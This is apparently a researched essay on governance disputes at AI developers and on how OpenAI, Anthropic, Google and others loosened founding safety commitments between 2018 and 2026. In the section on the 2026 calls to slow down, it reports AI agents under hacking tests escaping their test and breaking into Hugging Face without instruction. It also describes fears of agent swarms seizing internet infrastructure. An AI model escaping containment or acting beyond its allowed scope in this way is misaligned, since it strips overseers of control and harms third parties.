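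Sam Altman told a court in 2026 that Musk had also wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit and had a strong incentive to make Musk look hungry for power. But Musk's 2017 emails confirm that he asked for control, at least at first.

Musk lost because the other founders could find new funding more easily than he could replace them. He had already hired one prominent OpenAI researcher, Andrej Karpathy, for Tesla, but most of the staff stayed. In December 2018 he told the other founders that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or it would be irrelevant compared with Google. He was close to right about the cost, but Microsoft invested the following year, so OpenAI did not need Tesla.

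### The board dismisses Altman, November 2023

By 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. A majority could dismiss the chief executive. Employees had no vote, nor did investors such as Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, but by Monday the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. The directors also approached Dario Amodei about leading a merged OpenAI and Anthropic, but he declined.

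Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, signed it too. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, though not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

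The letter is poor evidence of what employees thought about Altman's honesty. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that sale would probably have collapsed if he had not returned. They had also heard his side first. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that the directors had reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Once most colleagues had signed, a holdout had little to gain, since the shares would be worth very little if those colleagues left.

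Sutskever testified that he signed because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Toner had reportedly told executives during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. The board's legal duty was to that mission, so she may well have been right about the law. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology. If the staff had moved there, they would have gone on building much the same models, with no nonprofit overseeing them. The directors could therefore have ended OpenAI without stopping the work, which is the position the entry argument describes.

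### Was the dismissal about safety?

The new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down. They did not think the dismissal arose from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. They concluded that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

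OpenAI has not published the full report, and the board that commissioned it was created by the deal that brought Altman back. Still, Shear had said much the same during the crisis. He wrote that before taking the job he had checked the reason for Altman's removal, and that it was not any specific disagreement on safety.

In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. At the 2026 trial, she testified that there was no single cause, but a pattern that involved "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

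Other witnesses described similar conduct:

- Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).
- Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she found him deceptive at times.
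- McCauley said the directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them. She also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

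These accounts support one another less than they seem to, because much of the material in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. But the year of preparation is evidence against a 2023 rumour that a sudden research breakthrough had frightened the board.

The lawyers' finding and the directors' testimony are compatible. The directors were not trying to slow OpenAI down, and nobody has shown that they thought AI was more dangerous than Altman did. But directors who meet a few times a year depend on the chief executive to tell them whether a model is safe. If they can't believe him, they can't oversee safety, even when everyone agrees about the risks. So "trust, not safety" accurately describes what they quarrelled about, but it is misleading if it suggests that safety was unaffected.

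### Two attorneys general and the nonprofit, 2024–2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would own some of the shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI said it needed more capital than it had once imagined and that investors wanted conventional equity.

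Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The Japanese investor SoftBank, which led a round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, could halve that total if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year.

This time the founder, the board and most of the financial backers were on the same side, and the obstacle was charity law. Whoever runs a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and an attorney general can go to court to enforce that. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because it is incorporated in Delaware. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because it operates and holds assets in California.

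Opponents could appeal to both officials but could not block the plan themselves. In February 2025, Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused, but his bid made it harder to argue that control of OpenAI was worth little. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief against the plan that April.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, citing its discussions with the two attorneys general. The final agreement in October was a compromise in which investors got ordinary shares and the nonprofit kept its power over the company's board.

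A walkout like the one in 2023 would have been useless against Jennings and Bonta, who needed nothing from OpenAI's employees. The old board had needed the staff, because without them it would have been overseeing a company with no employees. If everyone had left for Microsoft, the charity would still have owned its stake in the business and kept its rights over it, and the attorneys general could still have enforced the charity's purpose.

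The attorneys general also had more time than the 2023 board. The board had to win within days, before OpenAI's employees found new jobs, but the attorneys general could take a year while OpenAI had investors waiting. They probably didn't have to win a lawsuit either, since the prospect of one could make investors unsure whether their shares were valid.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring, though OpenAI said it had no such plans. Moving the offices would not have exempted the charity's existing assets from the law, and Delaware would still have had authority over the restructuring. When Bonta announced the settlement, he said OpenAI had promised to stay in California.

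The founders chose the nonprofit structure in 2015, and ten years later it stopped Altman from doing what he wanted. It is one of the better candidates for an imprint because it persisted after Altman, who helped create it, had changed his mind. But it persisted because outsiders enforced it, while OpenAI's staff and directors had been ready to give it up.

### Musk goes to court, 2024–2026

Musk sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, dropped the case, and sued again in federal court on 5 August. By then he had been running xAI for a year. He accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan for a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit. Altman replied that Musk wanted to hobble a competitor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

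Musk no longer had any formal power at OpenAI, so he turned to the court. He asked it to remove Altman and Brockman and change OpenAI's structure, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). He also sought damages for the nonprofit. The Decoder (2026) puts them at $134 billion, while Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) puts them at $150 billion. Musk had donated $38 million, by OpenAI's count.

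OpenAI's lawyers argued that Elon Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The founders had cited the same rival as their reason for starting OpenAI as a nonprofit.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

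The deadlines differed by claim, and The American Bazaar lists the cut-off dates as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two are three years and two years before Musk filed his federal lawsuit, and the third is three years before he added Microsoft as a defendant. A claim was too late if the harm had happened before its cut-off date. OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's first investment in 2019, so its lawyers could point to events well before all three dates.

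The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form cited by The Decoder, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. An appeal would be difficult because higher courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. Fortune (2026) quotes Gonzalez Rogers as saying there was so much evidence for this finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

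The lawsuit did produce evidence, including the sworn testimony about Altman's dismissal and most of the founders' early emails. Musk also admitted under questioning that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, and Gonzalez Rogers called the whole trial "a giant irony".

### Formal power and the power to leave

The other four episodes give much less support than Altman's return does to the idea that formal power at an AI developer means little against a leader who can leave and take the staff along. Many people came to that conclusion after he returned.

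| Episode | Who had the legal right to decide | Whom the staff followed | Who had the money and computing power | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's independence | Google | DeepMind's founders, probably | Google | Google |
| Musk's bid for control | OpenAI's board, where he had one vote | The other founders | Musk at first; other donors, then Microsoft | The other founders |
| Altman's dismissal | OpenAI's board | Altman | Microsoft, which backed Altman | Altman |
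| End of nonprofit control | OpenAI's board, subject to two attorneys general | OpenAI's leaders | Investors who wanted the change | Attorneys general on control; investors on ordinary shares |
| Musk's lawsuit | The court | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI |

The side with the legal right lost outright only in 2023. In every other case it won or got much of what it wanted. Having the money and computing power predicted the winner slightly better than having the staff's support, since DeepMind's founders lost despite their standing with their researchers. With only five cases, though, one different result would change the ranking.

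The OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023 had unusual advantages. Almost all of the staff joined the threat, and Microsoft had offered to hire them all. It had enough computers for their work and already had rights to the technology they had been developing. Employees who leave without those advantages can still do damage, but they rarely reverse a decision. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 after failing to have Altman removed, and he kept his job. In 2026, more than 580 Google employees signed a letter against a contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, but Google went ahead with it. Nolan reports that one safety researcher resigned over the contract and that some London staff tried to form a union.

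Another, simpler explanation for 2023 is that the directors handled it badly. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the board had acted in haste, without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond, and had not expected the turmoil that followed. The directors also gave employees almost no explanation. If they had lined up a successor, spoken to Microsoft first and published some of Sutskever's evidence, more of the staff might have stayed. There is no way to test this, but it is risky to generalize about boards from one that prepared so little.

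Anthropic's trust could face a crisis like the one at OpenAI after its board dismissed Altman. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei, they would need thousands of employees to keep working for his replacement. Amazon and Google already supply Anthropic with computing power, and either could hire many of those who left. The trust has no large charitable stake for an attorney general to protect, so it would rely mostly on its own votes.

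### What they were fighting about

DeepMind's bid for independence from Google came closest to a dispute over a founding belief. Its founders thought no single company should control AGI, and Google, which was paying for the research, disagreed. But the founders may also have wanted more freedom from their parent company, as most people in a subsidiary do.

In 2017 Musk and his co-founders largely agreed about AI but fell out over which of them should be in charge. The dispute was partly about principle, because they feared an "AGI dictatorship".

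The fight over the restructuring was about money and the legal promise that came with the nonprofit. Musk presented his lawsuit as a defence of the founding mission, but the jury decided the case on timing, and Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the danger of human extinction was outside the scope of the trial. Musk also owned a rival that stood to gain, which makes his claim to be defending the mission harder to accept.

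Neither side in any of the five cases proposed that the company stop competing to build advanced AI. DeepMind's founders wanted to build it outside Google, and Musk wanted to build it at Tesla. The attorneys general were protecting a charity's assets and safety commitments, and did not ask whether it should be competing. Shear came closest to a different view. Two months before the OpenAI board hired him, he had said publicly that he favoured slowing AI down considerably. But on his first day he wrote that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

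## Which founding commitments were dropped, which were kept, and why?

Open fights like those at DeepMind and OpenAI are rare. More often, a developer's leaders change a founding promise by rewriting a policy, and nobody has the power to stop them. Comparing the old and new policies shows what each company gave up, but its leaders' stated reasons are not always the main ones.

### OpenAI: sharing, the profit cap and the promise to step aside

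OpenAI's promise to share its research weakened first. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it that November. The GPT-4 Technical Report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware and training data, and cited the competitive landscape as well as safety.

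OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released two models whose weights anyone could download. DeepSeek's open model had come close to the best American ones that January, and soon afterwards Altman had said that OpenAI was on the wrong side of history about openness. Competition therefore plausibly explains both why OpenAI became closed and why it partly reopened.

OpenAI capped investors' profits in 2019, when it set up a company that could take their money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI explained in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap it might be tempted to chase unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous.

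Altman announced the end of the profit cap in May 2025. He wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not now that there were many strong AGI companies. That does not address the original worry, because a company with many competitors has at least as much reason to release a dangerous model early. The need to raise capital is a likelier motive. The October 2025 restructuring gave investors ordinary shares and, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, opened the way to a public listing, which would raise more money but also increase the pressure to make a profit.

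*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that the mission statement on OpenAI's tax return for 2024 no longer mentioned safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) linked the loss of the word "safely" to the restructuring. The change probably got more attention than it deserved, because the new sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't include that word either.

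The Charter's stop-and-assist clause, which promised help to a safety-minded rival close to AGI, is a more serious case. OpenAI was still citing the clause in 2023 as a safeguard against racing. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the new set of principles the company published on 26 April 2026, omits it. Altman wrote instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

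The Charter was still on OpenAI's website, with the clause about stepping aside intact, two months after Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, so that conclusion goes too far. OpenAI has not withdrawn or repeated the promise. The new wording is broader in one respect, because OpenAI might have to hold back even if it were in the lead. But it doesn't specify a trigger, whereas the Charter gave a typical one. Altman promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain why the new wording omits the clause.

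### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders wrote in 2023 that they did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Some people in AI safety had understood from its leaders that the company would stay slightly behind the frontier, and they complained when Claude 3 outscored GPT-4 on several standard tests in March 2024. Anthropic had not published such a promise, so at most it broke an informal understanding.

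Anthropic made its promise to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI describes the commitment as covering both development and deployment.

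For a time the policy affected what Anthropic released. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. Eight days earlier, though, it had narrowed the security standard for such models, which no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic never announced a pause in training during the 29 months the promise lasted.

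Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise. The company explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that it had hoped for, as Shapero (2026) reports in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

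TIME also reported that, in place of the promise, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic previously had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate, regardless of its rivals' progress, but it can now continue without adequate safeguards as long as a rival is ahead or level, which is most of the time in a close race.

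Some parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the policy now provides for regular risk reports and outside reviewers. These may help others notice a danger, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company can also change its rules easily, as the list of versions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows. Five of the nine versions up to July 2026 appeared that year.

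Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a promise to pause is useful mainly because it restrains a company that would rather continue. Competition was the most predictable reason it would want to, and the founders had warned about races six months before they made the promise.

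### The limits on military use

On the day Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. Hegseth wanted the company to drop two other limits, but it refused.

Anthropic was already a willing military supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. When the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

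Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from anyone affiliated with the department, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused a day early and gave a different reason for each of the two limits. He thought current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence and had offered to help improve them. That limit could therefore lapse as the technology gets better. He objected to surveillance because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture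 of anyone's life.

The penalties came the next day. President Trump's order covered only federal agencies, but Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell to the military, so literal enforcement of his declaration could have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power. The company told an appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

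Two courts then reached different conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process and misused the procurement law behind one designation. She noted that the department was still free to choose another supplier. She also found it hard to reconcile the alleged danger with an email that a senior official sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, saying the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

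On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority based its decision on Anthropic's role in shaping how each new version of Claude behaves, which could let the company limit what the military can do with it, and considered the company's motives irrelevant. The majority also thought that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice.

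Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case. If the September ruling stands, any developer that puts limits on military customers risks the same treatment, and such limits will become more expensive to keep.

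Anthropic told Judge Lin's court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But the founders' 2023 statement contains no pledge about weapons or surveillance, so the limits are not an original promise. They do express the founders' belief that a developer is responsible for how people use its models. The limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

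### Google, Meta, Safe Superintelligence and Musk

Google had made a broader promise about weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both pledges on 4 February 2025. Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, justified the change by saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. Hassabis had negotiated a limit much like this one when he sold DeepMind in 2014, and he now helped to end Google's.

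While Anthropic was resisting Hegseth, more than 100 Google employees asked for similar restrictions on Gemini, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Google later accepted a contract that allowed any lawful use. The 2014 condition may have influenced the staff, but not enough to change the company's decision.

Zuckerberg became the best-known defender of open model weights. In a July 2024 letter, he argued that open models were safer and would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's technology. A year later, after a disappointing model and a costly hiring campaign, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He may have changed his mind about the danger, having earlier called such fears farfetched. The shift would also suit Meta commercially,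 because it had begun to spend enough on its models to have a reason to keep them closed.

Safe Superintelligence has kept its promise to release no product before superintelligence. The promise has been fairly easy to keep because investors have so far supplied the money that customers would otherwise provide. But Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that the plan might change, either because superintelligence takes much longer than expected or because people benefit from seeing powerful AI in use.

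Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks earlier and launched it publicly that July, so it is unlikely that the letter's failure changed his plans. CNBC later reported that xAI had also given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission.

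### The commitments compared

The triggers in this table are judgements, since a company can have several reasons for a change and admit to only one. "Loosened" means the developer may now do something it had said it would not do.

| Commitment | Date of change | Who decided | Stated reason | Likely trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: publish research | 2019–23 | OpenAI's leaders | Safety, later also competition | Rivals | Less sharing; partly reversed in 2025 |
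| OpenAI: cap on profits | 2025 | Altman and the board, with two states' consent | Many strong AGI companies | Capital | Loosened |
| OpenAI: stop and assist | April 2026 | Altman | None | Unclear; perhaps rivals | Left out of new principles, not withdrawn |
| Anthropic: avoid advancing the frontier | 2023–24 | Founders | Lead over public models had shrunk | Rivals | Loosened |
| Anthropic: promise to pause | February 2026 | Anthropic's leaders | Rivals; no consensus or regulation | Rivals | Loosened, with more reporting |
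| Anthropic: military limits | February 2026 | Amodei | Reliability; democratic values | Government | Two kept, most others dropped |
| Google: no weapons | February 2025 | Google's leaders | Global competition | Government demand and rivals | Loosened |
| Meta: open weights | July 2025 | Zuckerberg | New safety concerns | Rivals and capital | Less sharing |
| Safe Superintelligence: no early product | No change by July 2026 | Sutskever | Avoid distraction | None yet | Kept |
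| Musk: pause training | 2023 | Musk | A pause was unrealistic | Rivals | Loosened |

Broken promises also make better news than kept ones, so a list like this probably contains too many of them.

New evidence about AI's dangers is not the most likely trigger in any row of the table, although Zuckerberg cited it. Altman makes the clearest claim to have learned from evidence, and his claim supports fewer limits. He now calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced and says it taught OpenAI to release models step by step.

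### How the four explanations fare

Competition explains most of the loosening of founding commitments. The founders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had quite different beliefs, yet all four companies relaxed a limit, and their leaders all cited rivals or a race that nobody could stop. Competition is also a convenient excuse, because a company that simply wanted more revenue would give the same reason.

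Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic gave up one limit but defended its military limits, because it faced competitive pressure over both. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. The founders' control over Anthropic can't explain the difference either, because much the same people made both decisions in the same week.

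Money might explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon but dropped its commitment to pause training. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025 by Dubach's figures, while a long pause could have made the company fall behind the leading developers. But Amodei knew before he refused that Hegseth was threatening far more than the loss of one contract, so the refusal is fairly good evidence that belief affected a costly decision.

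The founders' beliefs may also explain why Anthropic dropped the pause promise but kept the military limits. A promise to pause even if rivals did not conflicted from the start with the founders' argument for entering the race. Anthropic could hold to both only while it expected rivals or governments to adopt similar rules. When they did not, its leaders had to choose between the promise and staying in the race, and they gave up the promise. The military limits never forced that choice, because Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and keep training models.

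This could also mean that the original belief was correct. If pausing alone makes the world less safe, Anthropic was right to drop the promise. But in that case, it should have made the promise conditional on its rivals' behavior from the start, in 2023, when it was using the commitment to win trust.

### Did the need to be at the frontier outlast the limits?

Dubach thinks Anthropic's belief in staying at the frontier has survived well, while its hope for a race to the top is under strain. The other developers mostly fit this pattern. Four of the ten commitments would have required a developer to slow down or stop building: Anthropic's early restraint, its promise to pause, OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause and Musk's call for a pause. Anthropic and Musk have abandoned theirs, and OpenAI no longer lists its clause among its principles. Developers have more often kept limits on who may use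 a model or when customers can get it.

Some developers have kept their early caution or added to it. Anthropic has adopted limits that its founders never promised. Amodei writes that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though this also hampers possible competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic offered its new Mythos model to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work before putting a model of that class on general sale. Safe Superintelligence has stayed out of the product race. But none of these decisions required a developer to stop training stronger models.

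OpenAI has continued its push for scale while changing its main public justification. In 2018 it gave a safety reason for being at the cutting edge. In 2026 Altman explained its huge purchases of computing power by a belief in "universal prosperity", which he thinks requires cheap AI for everyone. He still worries about a few companies controlling superintelligence, much as the founders worried about an AGI dictatorship. But because the main justification changed, competition and money explain the continued push more easily than the persistence of the original belief does.

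## Did the 2026 calls to slow down change the founding beliefs?

Less than seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Dario Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI's leaders made similar appeals. These appeals are a good test of whether the founding beliefs can still change, because the leaders explained what had worried them while having to decide what to do with their own models. They changed their minds about speed but still believed their companies should be building advanced AI.

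In June, Anthropic already backed a pause, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries stopped on the same terms, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company thought that a developer that paused alone would mostly give the lead to developers that kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. OpenAI argued the same week that no single lab should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

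### From July to November

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its August investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The break-in hurt no one and did little economic damage.

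The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They complained that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories included company leaders such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta.

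On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe but doesn't show that he was right.

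Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Some of Anthropic's staff took the danger seriously enough to criticise the founders' strategy in public, even though the company hires people partly for their beliefs about AI.

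Amodei published his first essay on pacing that weekend. Sam Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. Six days later Amodei published a second essay, and Altman and Greg Brockman published one together.

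### What Amodei changed and what he kept

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

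Amodei urged every frontier developer to act as if it had suffered the break-in itself. He refused to dismiss the break-in as a rival's mistake, noting that Anthropic had had similar though less severe incidents. A founder who wanted to protect his beliefs could have dismissed it that way, so this is fairly good evidence that Amodei can revise a belief when the facts change.

He did not accept that he should have slowed down earlier. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a lot, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

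That argument follows closely from what Anthropic's founders wrote in March 2023, when they expected the most serious safety problems to appear only in systems near human level. Amodei's new position on speed therefore rests on the founders' earlier view of how safety research works. The argument also implies that Anthropic was right to keep building while it caught up with its rivals, a conclusion that suits Amodei's interests as chief executive.

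One weakness of this argument is that developers and governments could have used extra time in 2023 to work out how to verify a slowdown, even if there was little to learn from that year's models. Three years later, the July signatories were asking for tools to do this.

Amodei's second essay contains the clearest statement of what he kept: "Our theory of change remains the same today." He still opposes a halt because authoritarian states might then build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes developers can make it safe. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be made safe, but he made that promise in parentheses and gave no threshold for it.

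Amodei did change what he wants from governments. In an earlier essay, he wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on policies that "preserve optionality", that is, keep the world able to act later. He now wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole.

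### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

The principles that Altman published in April, before the break-in, had already left room for OpenAI to slow down. He went further at the Security Council. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he called any level of catastrophic risk unacceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He also said that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control. This standard is stricter than that of Amodei, who writes that developers can make the risks very small but never zero. It is also hard to see how OpenAI could meet Altman's standard when its chief scientist had written 17 days earlier that nobody had solved alignment.

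In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

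They favour measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and lower scores are better. Developers can calculate perplexity easily, but it doesn't measure part of what makes agents dangerous. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its perplexity.

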